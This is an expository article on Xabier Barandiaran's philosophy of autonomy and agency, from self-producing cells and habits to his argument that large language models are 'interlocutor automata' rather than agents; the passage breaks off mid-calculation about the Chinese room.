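# Xabier E. Barandiaran on autonomy, agency and large language models

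## Barandiaran's career and his thesis that minds sustain themselves

Xabier E. Barandiaran is a Basque philosopher of mind, biology and cognitive science at the University of the Basque Country (UPV/EHU). In almost all his writing, he asks what a system must be like to act on its own behalf, rather than merely move or do what someone built it to do. He starts from living things, which keep themselves in existence by their own activity, and he thinks that minds do something similar at their own level. He has gone on to ask whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are agents, and how digital technology affects the autonomy of the people who use it.

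### Career and collaborators

In 2002 Barandiaran was taking a master's degree at the University of Sussex in evolutionary and adaptive systems, a field that studies behaviour by simulating simple creatures and robots. An essay he wrote there for a course by the philosopher Margaret Boden, *Function* (2002), had the word "autonomous" in its subtitle. He defended his doctoral thesis at UPV/EHU on 17 June 2008 and won the Extraordinary Doctorate Award for it. *Xabier E. Barandiaran*, a profile by the Basque science foundation Ikerbasque, lists research stays at Sussex, at the Autonomous Systems Laboratory of the Polytechnic University of Madrid, and at institutes in Austria, France and Sweden. He is now an Ikerbasque Research Associate Professor in UPV/EHU's philosophy department. In 2020 the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) gave him its award for a distinguished early-career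 investigator, which it says typically goes to people who don't yet have tenure (ISAL, 2020). He has also worked on free software and digital democracy.

The University of the Basque Country's staff record *Xabier Eugenio Barandiaran Fernandez* and the thesis record both list Barandiaran's supervisor as "Alvaro Muñoz Bergareche", almost certainly a mistake for Álvaro Moreno Bergareche. The first name and second surname match, Moreno worked in the same research group as Barandiaran, and the two published together before and after the thesis defence.

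That group is the IAS-Research Centre for Life, Mind and Society. In *Historial científico-técnico de los últimos cinco años del equipo de investigación* (2019), a record of five years' work, its members describe themselves as philosophers and scientists who study what sets organisms apart from molecules and mechanisms. Some model the chemistry of the first cells, while others work on the idea of biological function, embodied and social cognition, or bioethics. The concept of autonomy connects these areas of research.

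Moreno, by then an emeritus professor, supplied much of the biology. *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) explains what autonomy means for organisms in the context of the origin and evolution of life. Moreno and Barandiaran had applied the same approach to cognitive science in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive* (2006). They objected that researchers had learned a lot about how cognitive agents work without settling what makes a system cognitive, and they looked for the answer in a system's internal organisation rather than its outward performance.

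Ezequiel Di Paolo, who sat on the thesis committee, trained in nuclear engineering in Argentina and then earned a doctorate in computer science and artificial intelligence at Sussex, according to the author note to *Sensorimotor Life* (2017). His field is enactivism, the view that minds arise from the activity of a self-sustaining, embodied being in its world rather than from computation over internal representations. Barandiaran took the central idea of his thesis from Di Paolo, that a habit can sustain itself much as an organism does.

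### A cell that makes its own membrane

In *Mental Life*, a 2007 chapter that shares its title with the thesis, Barandiaran uses a very simple cell to introduce the vocabulary. He borrows the cell from a computer simulation by Fabio Mavelli and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo. Ruiz-Mirazo also belongs to IAS-Research. Inside the cell, four kinds of molecule form a ring of reactions in which each kind produces the next and the fourth produces the first again. Raw material flows in and waste flows out. The network also produces a fifth kind of molecule, which assembles into a membrane around it. The membrane holds the reacting molecules together and controls what passes in and out, and the reactions would not last without it.

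The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production *autopoiesis*. Barandiaran uses the wider term *autonomy* for the organisation of a system whose processes sustain one another and so set its viability conditions, which it must meet to continue. Each process in the cell is also precarious, meaning it would run down without the others. If the inflow is cut off or the membrane dissolves, the ring of reactions stops.

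Barandiaran derives norms from this arrangement. If one reaction runs too slowly, the ring fails to close and the cell collapses, so there is a rate at which that reaction ought to run, and no designer or observer had to set it. Whether a molecule outside the cell counts as food, poison or neither also depends on what the cell's chemistry can do with it. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, proposed that a basic metabolism of this kind can explain how purposes and standards of good functioning arise in nature. The simulation supports only part of this claim. A cell that acts for itself must also regulate its exchange with the environment, for example by using energy to pump out ions before it bursts, and Barandiaran notes that this feature comes from the theory and not from Mavelli and Ruiz-Mirazo's model.

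Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch built enactivism on this foundation in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They opposed cognitivism, which treats the mind as a device that takes in information, computes a plan over inner representations and then acts. Enactivists put action first. An organism moves, its movements change what it senses, and through this loop it creates a world that matters to it. The mutual influence between a system and its environment is called coupling.

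### From the first cells to nervous systems

The thesis, *Mental life. A naturalized approach to the autonomy of cognitive agents* (2008), asks whether minds are organised in the same way as cells, but in a different material. Barandiaran uses concepts such as information and representation only after deriving them from simpler ones, and he wants a description general enough to fit minds that evolution on Earth never produced. In the chapter he remarks that psychology has no agreed simplest case to start from, as Niels Bohr had in physics with the hydrogen atom.

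He begins the thesis with three conditions for agency, which he later developed with Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. He argues that a chemical network able to enclose, maintain and repair itself already meets them. He then turns to more complex cases, studying three organisms: the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the jellyfish *Aglantha digitale* and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*.

A bacterium can swim towards food, but the chapter gives two reasons why a single cell cannot develop this ability very far. The chemistry that links its sensing to its movement shares a small space with the chemistry that keeps it alive, and becomes more likely to disrupt that chemistry as it grows more elaborate. A bigger cell would have more room but would struggle to connect its sensors to its motors while moving as a unit. Animals such as jellyfish overcame the problem with nerve cells, which carry electrical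 signals quickly between sensing surfaces and moving parts. The nervous system still depends on the body's metabolism, but its moment-to-moment activity does not have to do any metabolic work. Barandiaran calls this a decoupling, and it opens a new domain in which patterns can form.

The roundworm has a nervous system and behaves adaptively. Barandiaran nevertheless denies that it has a mind in his sense.

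### Why metabolism is not enough

His reason is that evolution has fixed the worm's behaviour almost completely. The number and function of its neurons are the same from one individual to the next, and its behaviour is highly stereotyped. He compares it with a Braitenberg vehicle, a toy robot whose sensors connect directly to its wheels. A living body built the worm's circuit and an engineer built the vehicle's, but this makes no difference to how the behaviour is produced. If a mutant worm has faulty sensors and keeps moving in ways that harm it, its metabolism suffers, but nothing in its neural activity marks these movements as mistakes or sets them apart from useful ones.

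This bears on a proposal that Di Paolo had explored, following the philosopher Hans Jonas. Di Paolo had observed that a robot shows no concern when it fails at its task, and asked whether it might lack concern because it lacks a metabolism, since organisms care about what they do because their existence depends on it. If so, roboticists would have to build living chemistry or give up on creating genuine intentions. To Barandiaran, the worm suggests that even living chemistry would not be enough to create them.

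He argues that larger brains are different because of their size. A nervous system is constrained from outside by its innate wiring and by bodily signals such as pain and pleasure. The larger the brain, the smaller the share of its connections that genes can specify. Bodily signals cannot fill the gap, because they evaluate an action without specifying a better one. Pain may mark a movement as harmful, but it doesn't indicate which of a thousand other movements would have worked. The nervous system has to settle that through its own history of activity, which produces constraints that neither the genes nor the metabolism contain.

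He later added more everyday cases. If an experimenter artificially induces thirst in someone whose body doesn't need water, that person still intends to drink. A player who takes a deliberate strategic risk and dies as a result has still thought hard and well by any ordinary standard. Conversely, if staying alive were enough for cognition, digestion would be a cognitive process, and so would falling off a cliff for as long as the person was alive.

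I find it natural to read these cases as stronger than the worm.

The worm argument assumes that having a mind depends only on the causal organisation of behaviour, whatever body produces it, and a defender of metabolism would dispute that. The examples of thirst and the fatal gamble don't need this assumption to show that the standards by which people succeed and fail in thought can differ from the standards of staying alive.

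### How habits come to form a mental life

Barandiaran's positive account goes through five steps:

1. Patterns of neural activity form that support particular ways of sensing and moving, at first with the help of innate wiring and bodily signals.
2. Some of these patterns come to depend on the behaviour they produce, so that the activity steadies the behaviour and the behaviour steadies the activity.
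3. Patterns also come to depend on one another within the nervous system.
4. These dependences knit together into a web, which relies less and less on innate wiring and bodily signals.
5. Keeping the web intact becomes the main principle that regulates both brain activity and behaviour.

The second step comes from a simulation by Di Paolo. He evolved simulated robots to approach a light while keeping their artificial synapses stable, and then swapped their left and right sensors. The robots lost their way and their synapses became unstable. The instability made them move more or less at random until they happened on a way of approaching the light again, and then the synapses settled. He had not selected them for coping with the swap. Di Paolo modelled the test on people who wore inverting goggles and, after about two weeks of great difficulty, began to act coherently again. Because he had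 selected the robots for both stable synapses and approaching the light, the result shows that such a loop is possible, but not how common it is in animals.

Di Paolo called these loops habits. For Barandiaran too, a habit is a pattern of perceiving and acting that repetition sustains. Surfing, which he mentions as a skill that does little for survival, is a good example. A surfer feels the board tilt, shifts weight, and feels the tilt change. Each ride alters the nervous system a little, which makes the same coordination easier next time, so the surfer does it again. The habit has its own viability conditions: waves of roughly the right kind, a familiar board, and frequent enough practice. It may fade if the surfer moves inland, even though the body stays healthy, and it may thrive in dangerous water that puts the body at risk.

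Barandiaran calls a self-sustaining web of such habits "mental life" and compares it to a living cell. Patterns of brain activity correspond to the cell's chemical reactions, the stream of sensation and movement to its flow of matter and energy, and the control of that stream through behaviour to the work of its membrane. A mind should therefore break down without a world to engage with, as a cell dies without material from outside. He cites the severe personality disorders that follow long solitary confinement, which fit his account but would also fit most accounts on which people need stimulation and company.

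The five steps describe a limit that real brains approach to different degrees and may never reach. He draws no line at which mental life begins, but a bacterium swimming towards sugar is far from that limit.

### Bittorio and the quarrel within enactivism

By the 2010s several prominent enactivists had dropped autonomy from their theories. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë explained perception by a person's mastery of the regular ways movement changes sensation. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin concentrated on showing that basic minds need no representations. In a 2014 IAS-Research seminar, *Enactivism without autonomy?*, Barandiaran asked what had gone wrong. He published his full answer in the philosophy journal *Topoi* in 2017, arguing that without autonomy these theories cannot explain who the perceiver is or by what standard a perceiver gets anything right. Even a missile that tracks its target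 is attuned to how its movements change its input.

He put part of the blame on the founders, and especially on Bittorio, the model Varela, Thompson and Rosch used to illustrate autonomy in *The Embodied Mind*. Bittorio is a cellular automaton, a ring of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each time step, all the cells update at once, each by a rule that depends on the states of other cells. Varela, Thompson and Rosch placed the ring in a random environment of 0s and 1s, which could alter some of its cells on contact, and tuned the rules so that only certain sequences of contacts changed the ring's overall pattern. They concluded that Bittorio, through its own closed organisation, picks out a domain of significance from a random background.

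Barandiaran objects that Bittorio cannot affect its environment, so it can never change what it senses. Even if it could act, its environment is random and has no regularities to exploit. *The Embodied Mind* defines enactivism by the recurrent loops of sensing and moving through which perception guides action, but Bittorio, its main example of autonomy, has no such loop. Readers interested in these loops could therefore conclude that the loops had nothing to do with autonomy. The criticism is hard to answer as a point about the model, although Barandiaran grants that Varela had reached a better formulation by 1992, in a text that few people read.

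Barandiaran's repair replaces the components of the closed network. Maturana and Varela described it as neurons acting on neurons, with the world as a source of disturbance. In his version the components are patterns of activity, each of which exists only while the body is engaged with its surroundings in the right way. He and Miguel Aguilera, with others, built simulated robots that lost such patterns when they received a recording of the same sensations and could not control them. The loop through the world is therefore part of the network. This change also lets him extend the 2008 account. An animal's movements could in principle change its sensations in a vast range of ways, and its habits select the small part of that range in which it actually lives. Within that part, habits compete, follow one another and support one another. The irreversible loss of this organisation would be mental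 death. The organisation also generates a norm, which is to act in ways that preserve the ability to act.

He leaves it to neuroscience to establish how far real brains are organised like this. He points to several theories of large-scale brain activity that would fit, but concedes that it is hard to determine how much their patterns form one interdependent whole.

### *Sensorimotor Life*

*Sensorimotor Life* (2017), by Di Paolo, the artificial intelligence researcher Thomas Buhrmann, and Barandiaran, gives the account a fuller theory of skill. It first uses the mathematics of dynamical systems to describe the different regularities between movement and sensation. It then takes up an old puzzle about learning: if people must already understand something to perceive it, how do they come to perceive anything new?

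Their answer adapts the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea of equilibration. A person meets a new situation with the schemes, or organised ways of acting, that they already have. When a scheme fails, it changes until it works again and fits with the others. The person doesn't need to understand the new situation beforehand, because the scheme's failure starts the change. On this theory, agency belongs to the whole organised network of schemes. One reviewer, in *A world-involving theory of agency*, thought the book answered the standing complaints that sensorimotor theories of perception were vague about whether they needed internal representations and had no proper account of agency.

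### Do mental norms still depend on biological ones?

Many who share Barandiaran's starting point do not accept that there is a second kind of autonomy. The philosopher of biology Mossio summarises the theory of biological autonomy as holding that a system is an agent if its own organisation makes its behaviour possible and the behaviour helps to maintain that organisation. Wayne Christensen, Cliff Hooker and Mark Bickhard hold that biological autonomy is the only kind, and that cognition differs from the rest of life in the complexity of its interactions and its use of representations. They could say that the surfer is drawn to the waves by pleasure, excitement and company, and that these are biological rewards operating far from their original use. Barandiaran's own first step, in which bodily signals help to form the patterns, gives this reply some support.

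He replies that mental life depends on a living body but cannot be reduced to biology. In the chapter, he even makes the body's regulation of itself, which people experience as emotion, part of how a mind forms and maintains itself. But hunger reaches the web of habits as a disturbance from within that the web has to accommodate, and it does not determine what counts as a good move in backgammon. Someone can succeed at either level while failing at the other, and a single set of biological norms cannot explain why. He also resists reducing skill to social norms. In a 2026 paper listed by PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, he and his co-authors argue that craft skills answer to bodily standards that social norms leave partly open.

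The reply works against the view that survival sets the standard for every action. It is weaker against the more modest view that biology supplies the motives and experience merely redirects them, because that view agrees with Barandiaran's about the surfer and the backgammon player. Evidence that preserving the web has become the main principle of regulation in some animals, his fifth step, would distinguish the two views, but neither the thesis nor the later work includes a measurement of this. Barandiaran also did not decide in 2007 whether the living body is indispensable. He imagined a robot controlled by cultured neurons, with an artificial internal environment that fed back to them exactly as a body does, and left open whether it could have a mental life.

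## What makes a system an agent

Barandiaran's theory of mind needs an account of agency that covers a bacterium as well as a person. He, Di Paolo and Rohde gave that account in full in *Defining Agency* (2009). They complained that researchers in cognitive science and robotics liked the word "agent" because it let them avoid arguments about minds and representations, and that few asked what makes something an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook applies the word to anything one can view as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, such as wheels or arms. But perceiving and acting are what agents do, so this definition presupposes what it should explain.

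Barandiaran and colleagues start by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They expect nobody to dispute this description, and they turn its three parts into conditions called individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

### Who draws the boundary?

An observer can group almost anything into a system, such as the table, pen and lamp that make up a "workplace" for the person who works there. Physical forces hold a clock together, but what belongs to it *as a clock* depends on people who want to tell the time. Robots are usually individuals only in that their parts hold together and a designer finds the whole useful.

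The individuality condition requires an agent to distinguish itself from its environment through its own activity, as a cell does by continually rebuilding itself and its membrane. This requirement avoids an infinite regress. If every agent's boundary depended on an observer, that observer, also an agent, would need a second observer to draw its boundary, and so on.

The regress shows only that some agents must draw their own boundaries. Someone could accept that and still count robots as agents whose boundaries we draw. Barandiaran and colleagues follow Hans Jonas in treating an identity that a system defines for itself as different in kind from one that people assign to it, and they reserve the word "agent" for systems that define their own.

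### The bird and the diver

An agent and its environment affect each other, so their coupling alone doesn't explain why an action belongs to the agent. One proposal is that the agent is the side that gathers and channels the energy for what happens. This works for a cell that pumps out ions, but it fails for a gliding bird, because the wind supplies most of the energy while the bird steers with slight movements of its wings.

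Another proposal is to identify agency by statistical influence, meaning changes in the system that reliably come before changes in its surroundings. The counterexample is a person diving off a cliff and another person falling off it. Only the dive is an action, but gravity and air resistance dominate both descents except for a split second at the start, and an investigator would need a large sample of nearly identical cases to detect the difference.

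Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for something weaker than causation. An agent modulates the coupling, which means that it changes some of the conditions under which the coupling takes place. They write this as three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p ∈ Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. The first two equations are symmetrical because how each state changes depends on both. Q stands for all the conditions and constraints on the interaction between agent and environment, and p for some of those conditions at a given time. The asymmetry is in the third equation, where the agent's own state changes p during an interval T and E does not appear.

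Before the jump, the diver's body interacts with solid ground. A sequence of muscle movements (a change in S) alters p so drastically that the diver enters free fall. Gravity then causes most of the motion, but under conditions the diver created. The same movements made well back from the edge would produce only a hop, so the action also depends on the rest of Q. The environment can change the conditions too, as when a ledge crumbles, but an agent changes them systematically and repeatedly.

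The three admit that this treatment is incomplete. The modeller can often choose whether to treat a quantity as a parameter that the agent modulates or as one more variable in a two-way coupling. They argue that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, are hard to rewrite as ordinary variables, but they have no general rule for identifying them. This is a serious gap because the first condition was meant to remove the dependence on an observer, and the modeller's choice reintroduces it.

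Even so, the condition is definite enough to raise problems for other theories. The free energy principle holds that organisms keep themselves in their expected states by minimising a quantity from information theory. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, report an argument by Miguel Aguilera and others that the principle's mathematics applies only to systems with symmetrical interactions, which would make it unsuitable for modelling agents. Kiverstein and his colleagues think it is too soon to give up on combining the two approaches. They distinguish a swinging pendulum from a system that selects actions to change its relation to its environment, and think the principle may be able to model both.

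### Why a tremor is not an action

The normativity condition requires an agent to *regulate* its coupling with its environment, so that it can succeed or fail by a standard arising from its own organisation. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremor, but the tremor is not something they do, because no norm of theirs governs it. Planets can't fail to follow the laws of nature, so those laws are not norms for them. An observer's opinion of how well a system performs does not give the system a norm either. Social norms can count if the individual adopts them and is affected by whether they meet them.

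Tomczyk (2024) points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that an adaptive movement can miss its target, and that it may be very hard to tell such a miss from a dysfunctional movement.

Barandiaran and colleagues run five cases through the conditions:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
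| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten gets the warmth it needs, but its mother does the regulating. A patient on an operating table is in the same position. The cases also show that individuality comes first, since activity and norms both require an individual.

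### The full definition

These conditions tell us which systems are agents. Barandiaran and colleagues also wanted to describe an organisation that would produce all three properties. In their definition, a system is an agent for a particular coupling with its environment if and only if:

1. It is an autonomous system that is open to its environment.
   - It is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. Cut off from the network, any of them would tend to run down.
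   - Its environment consists of the outside processes that can affect it and that it affects.
   - It depends on certain conditions, which it specifies itself and which depend in turn on the environment.
2. It modulates the coupling adaptively.
   - It alters the constraints that determine the coupling.
   - The alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system.

None of these terms presupposes agency, so the definition avoids the circularity they objected to. It also makes agency relative to a coupling. The kitten is not an agent in being warmed, but it could be one a minute later when it crawls towards its mother.

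On this definition, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. A living thing that has to regulate its exchanges with its environment qualifies. The processes in the network need not be chemical. They could be large-scale patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits, so mental life could have an agency of its own. The system's identity must be at risk at the relevant level, and its activity must compensate for the threat. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system which only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency, however well it performs.

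Whether life is sufficient for agency depends on what counts as alive. Tomczyk explains that, for Di Paolo, a system could in theory produce itself but be unable to compensate when conditions turn against it. If such a system counts as alive, it is a living thing that is not an agent. The 2009 claim that life is sufficient avoids this problem because it covers only living systems whose conditions require them to regulate their interactions.

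A bacterium is also a very limited agent. It swims up a chemical gradient guided only by changes in one intensity over time, and none of its behaviour depends on a notion of its own position. Animals with nervous systems can use order and distance in their surroundings, and humans also use symbols for space and time.

### Microbes, smartphones and groups

Several critics and sympathisers have questioned where the agent ends. Tomczyk reports Fred Cummins's objection about the kitten. If an observer treats the mother and her kittens as one system, the movement comes from inside it, and the family seems to meet all three conditions. The full definition partly answers this, because it requires a network of mutually dependent processes, and grouping animals together doesn't create one. A mother cat survives without her kittens, but her milk dries up if they stop suckling, so at least some of the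 processes in the family do depend on each other.

Tomczyk uses the conditions to admit agents that are not themselves alive. Her first example is a person who works so closely with a smartphone or a computer program that each continually affects the other. She argues that they form a single system, which pursues a goal the person could not have reached alone. She concedes that the human part is what meets the conditions, but thinks this doesn't matter because the activity is spread over the whole system.

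I think it matters that a person who puts down the phone carries on living, because the definition requires each process in the network to run down without the others. For Tomczyk's argument to work, the network would have to consist of joint activities that exist only while the two are coupled, and she does not show that these activities sustain one another.

Her case for groups is stronger. She holds that members create and maintain a group's norms through language, so the norms need not come from outside. John Mingers objects that a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave it or belong to several at once. To avoid this problem, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann had proposed treating acts of communication, rather than people, as the components. That fits a definition built on processes, but Mingers replies that Luhmann never properly explained how communications arise from what individuals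 do.

The opposite worry is that even a single organism may be less self-contained than the theory suggests. Reynolds and Baedke (2025), in *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement*, argue that research on metabolism and on the microbes living in and on their hosts challenges the ideas of self-production and autonomy, because it seems to emphasise symbiosis and dependence on others. They want enactivism to moderate its commitment to the theory of autopoiesis.

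They criticize enactivism in general, and the 2009 definition can partly accommodate their criticism because it describes an open system that depends on outside processes. Where host and microbes sustain each other, the definition seems to place some microbial processes inside the agent. But the agent then no longer coincides with the animal, and it contains other agents. Barandiaran and colleagues had left a version of this problem open when they asked whether features of the environment that regularly depend on an agent should count as part of it.

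### A simulated cell that can fail

The definition bases an agent's norms on its viability conditions but gives no way to measure those norms. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) built a model to do this in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*. Earlier models had usually treated viability as a boundary between life and death, so they could not represent a failure from which the organism recovers. Modellers also tended either to set the boundary by hand and study behaviour, or to derive it from metabolism and leave behaviour out.

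The simulated metabolism has two quantities: *a*, the concentration of chemicals that make more of themselves, and *f*, the concentration of food. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, *a* changes as follows:

da/dt = 0.5fa² − 0.075a³ − a

The first term is self-production from food, the second is the reverse reaction, and the third is decay. If *f* stays below about 1.09, the cell dies whatever its starting state. At *f* = 1.4, a cell that starts above a threshold of *a* ≈ 1.76 settles at 7.57, and one that starts below it declines to zero. The modellers chose the reaction rates, but the threshold follows from the reactions.

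Barandiaran and Egbert divide a cell's possible states into three regions, which gives more detail than a single boundary would. In the viable region, the cell will survive if nothing changes. In the precarious region, it is dying, but more food could still save it. In the terminal region, food cannot increase fast enough to save it. For each point in the precarious region, they calculated the smallest steady increase in food that would rescue the cell, and they called the resulting map the normative field. A cell follows its norm when the effect of its behaviour correlates positively with this field.

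They then let the cell swim. It went straight ahead while food seemed to be increasing and turned in a random direction when food seemed to be decreasing, with some error in its sensing. Of three cells that started at different distances from the richest spot, two survived, one of them after going the wrong way twice. The third was moving in the right direction near the end but was too late and too slow, which shows that a cell can follow its norm and still die. In a second version, cells that swam directly towards the food survived from a wider range of starting states than cells that stayed put.

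The model's weakness is that the cell's swimming depends only on food and not on *a*, so a thriving cell climbs the gradient just as a starving one does. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that a system can follow a norm blindly in this way, and they question whether it would then be an agent. In the bacterium that passed the 2009 test, by contrast, swimming depended on metabolism. Barandiaran and Egbert's model shows how to measure norm-following, but it is doubtful that the cell in it is an agent.

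### Habits as candidates for agency

Robots that physically produce themselves have proved difficult to build. As Kiverstein and colleagues describe, some researchers have tried to build robots with self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving, and a 2014 model of habits by Egbert and Barandiaran belongs to this work.

Later work applied the 2009 definition to a simulation in which a simple robot's sensors and motors interact with a deformable medium. Patterns of sensing and moving can maintain themselves in this simulation, and these patterns, not the robot's body, are the candidates for agency. The analysis concluded that some of them qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. It also compared this adaptation with two kinds of bacterial swimming, one that depends on metabolism and one that doesn't.

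This simulation is the most direct test so far of the idea that agency doesn't require life. It supports the idea in principle, but people wrote the rules under which the patterns persist, and a simulation can't show whether animal habits are organised in the same way.

### Do agents have their own kind of causality?

Barandiaran and Egbert had said that a norm only describes what the cell would need in order to survive, and that only the cell's organisation has causal effects. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) examines what that organisation does and argues that agents have a distinctive kind of causality.

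Barandiaran begins with a whispered word, which carries about a billionth of a joule but can set millions of people travelling to another country. Pushing them there would take somewhere between a billion and a million billion joules. His point is that the travellers move for reasons, with forces they generate themselves. The difference in energy alone proves little, since a spark in a gunpowder store also releases far more energy than it carries.

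Barandiaran distinguishes two kinds of emergence. In structural emergence, a law accounts for the pattern, given its components and surrounding conditions, as with crystals or traffic jams. In organisational emergence, different parts do different jobs that together keep a particular whole going, as in a cell. A tornado is in between. It sustains itself for a while and has large effects, but it cannot do anything to keep itself going when the weather changes.

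Barandiaran uses a sieve to explain how a whole can be a cause. Predicting which particles of flour will pass through requires knowing the size of the holes, and tracking each particle adds little, because the sieve's structure selects the particles. Similarly, an agent's organisation selects among small fluctuations in its own parts and channels them into action towards a goal. He also quotes the philosopher Denis Walsh, who holds that the means in a goal-directed system depend on the goal, so that if the goal stays the same and the circumstances change, the means change to suit. The simulated cell only partly meets this standard, because it changes course when the food is elsewhere but not when its need for food changes.

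Barandiaran grants that the whole is no different from all its constituents and their relations taken together, but he denies that individual parts or their averages can explain what the whole does. Many reductionists could accept this as a claim about explanation. Jaegwon Kim's challenge, which the paper cites, is harder to meet. Kim argues that if the interactions of the molecules are enough to produce each movement, then either the whole has nothing left to cause or the movement has two complete causes. The sieve doesn't remove this difficulty, because it is made of particles too, and a complete account of the particles would include those in the sieve.

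## Why he says language models are not agents, and what he says they are

Companies that sell LLMs increasingly market them as agents, and some philosophers accept the word. Barandiaran examined this claim in *Transforming Agency* (2024; revised journal version 2025), written with Lola S. Almendros of the University of Salamanca's Institute for Science and Technology Studies. They tested LLMs against the three 2009 conditions for agency and concluded that an LLM is not an autonomous agent. They think this conclusion is not enough, because people talk to these machines every day, and a list of what the machines lack doesn't explain what happens in those conversations.

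### How a language model produces text

Barandiaran and Almendros base their argument on only a few technical facts, mostly about GPT-3, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later ones. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, or word fragment, that might come next. A loss function measures how far these probabilities were from the token that actually followed, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. Further training rewards answers that people, or other models, rate highly. The parameters stay fixed after training.

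In use, the model takes text such as "Elephants don't play" and scores all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. A program picks one, perhaps "chess", adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Only the text carries over from one step to the next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and uses notes and photographs to guide himself.

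Engineers turn such a model into an "agent" by building software around it. They give it files for summaries and to-do lists, have it divide a goal into steps and check its own output, connect it to browsers and other programs, or have several copies work on each other's results.

### The verdict, condition by condition

An LLM fails the individuality condition completely. People build, store, power and repair it, and none of its own activity helps to keep it in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through, the parameters that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. With a bacterium, it is clear what the individual is, because the bacterium builds its own boundary.

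An LLM also fails the normativity condition, because nothing is at stake for it. Its wrong answers don't endanger it, whereas a bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve. Its standards come from the loss function and from people's ratings. As behavioural evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find errors in its last answer when asked to look for them, but doesn't notice them unprompted.

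The point about the loss function is weaker than it looks, because natural selection also shaped the bacterium from outside, and the loss function no longer operates once training ends. On Barandiaran's theory, the difference that matters is that the bacterium is precarious now and the model isn't. A company may withdraw a model that performs badly, but that doesn't make the model precarious, any more than throwing away bad clocks makes clocks precarious.

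Language models fail the interactional asymmetry condition only in part. A model on its own does nothing until it receives a prompt, and then the prompt and the parameters determine its output, apart from some randomness in picking tokens. But each token becomes input for the next step, so the model's output changes the conditions of its later activity. Notes, plans and tools extend this control. A model that opens a web page, saves what it finds and revises its plan has produced much of the input it then responds to. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to something that rolls downhill but can partly reshape the slope.

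They still withhold full asymmetry, partly because the system has no norms of its own to guide the interaction. By the 2009 definition that is the wrong reason, because a person with a Parkinson's tremor is the source of the movement even though no norm governs it. An LLM agent that works for hours on its own may therefore meet the asymmetry condition as fully as anything that isn't an individual can.

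### An automaton that can hold a conversation

Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish three terms to explain what an LLM is. An *operation* is a sequence of events that an observer can describe as leading to some end state, as when a computer sorts a list. An *action* is defined by the agent who performs it. A *task* is anything that can be either an operation or an action. Summarising a report is an action when a student does it and an operation when a model does. These terms let people call a machine a writer or a painter without implying that it is an agent.

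An LLM is therefore an automaton. It runs through long operations without supervision, but it does not set its own identity or norms. Unlike a clock's, its output is "purpose-structured". People wrote the training texts to explain, persuade or get something repaired, and the model reproduces the structure that those purposes gave the writing. A chatbot's recipe, for example, goes from ingredients to finished dish in the order a cook needs, although the chatbot itself has no goal of making a meal. Later training also makes the output "purpose-bounded", meaning it mostly stays within what people recognise as sensible.

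Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton" in both senses of "interlocutor", because it can take part in a conversation and because it stands between people and the mass of digitised writing. They also call it a "library-that-talks". Since people also use language to give instructions, the library can take commands and issue them, even to itself. Barandiaran and Almendros explain the products that companies sell as agents in this way.

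The user supplies the rest of the conversation. In the enactive view, people talking to each other act together rather than trading separate moves, and an answer completes what a question begins. People are so used to this that they rehearse arguments with friends who aren't there. A chatbot's replies do come from outside the user, but the user still imagines the partner, which Barandiaran and Almendros call a phantom. The user's experience of conversation is genuine, even though nobody is on the other side. The user also ignores wrong answers and redirects the exchange when it goes off course, so the pair can recover from mistakes that would ruin an unattended machine's work.

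Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, take this further and argue that only the human gives the exchange meaning. Their evidence includes an analysis of chat logs from early ChatGPT users. When users said they were about to send files, the program would produce a long, useless answer before the files arrived, so users learned to write prompts that prevented this. Better training could fix that fault, but it would not affect the claim that only the human has anything at stake.

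### The Chinese room at full scale

In John Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching symbols and passes fluent Chinese replies out of the room. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Barandiaran and Almendros calculate how long the person would need if the rulebook were GPT-3.

They take an essay of 1,750 tokens and a summary of 250, which makes 2,000 tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and they count roughly one arithmetic operation per parameter for each token:

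2,000 × 175 billion = 350 trillion operations

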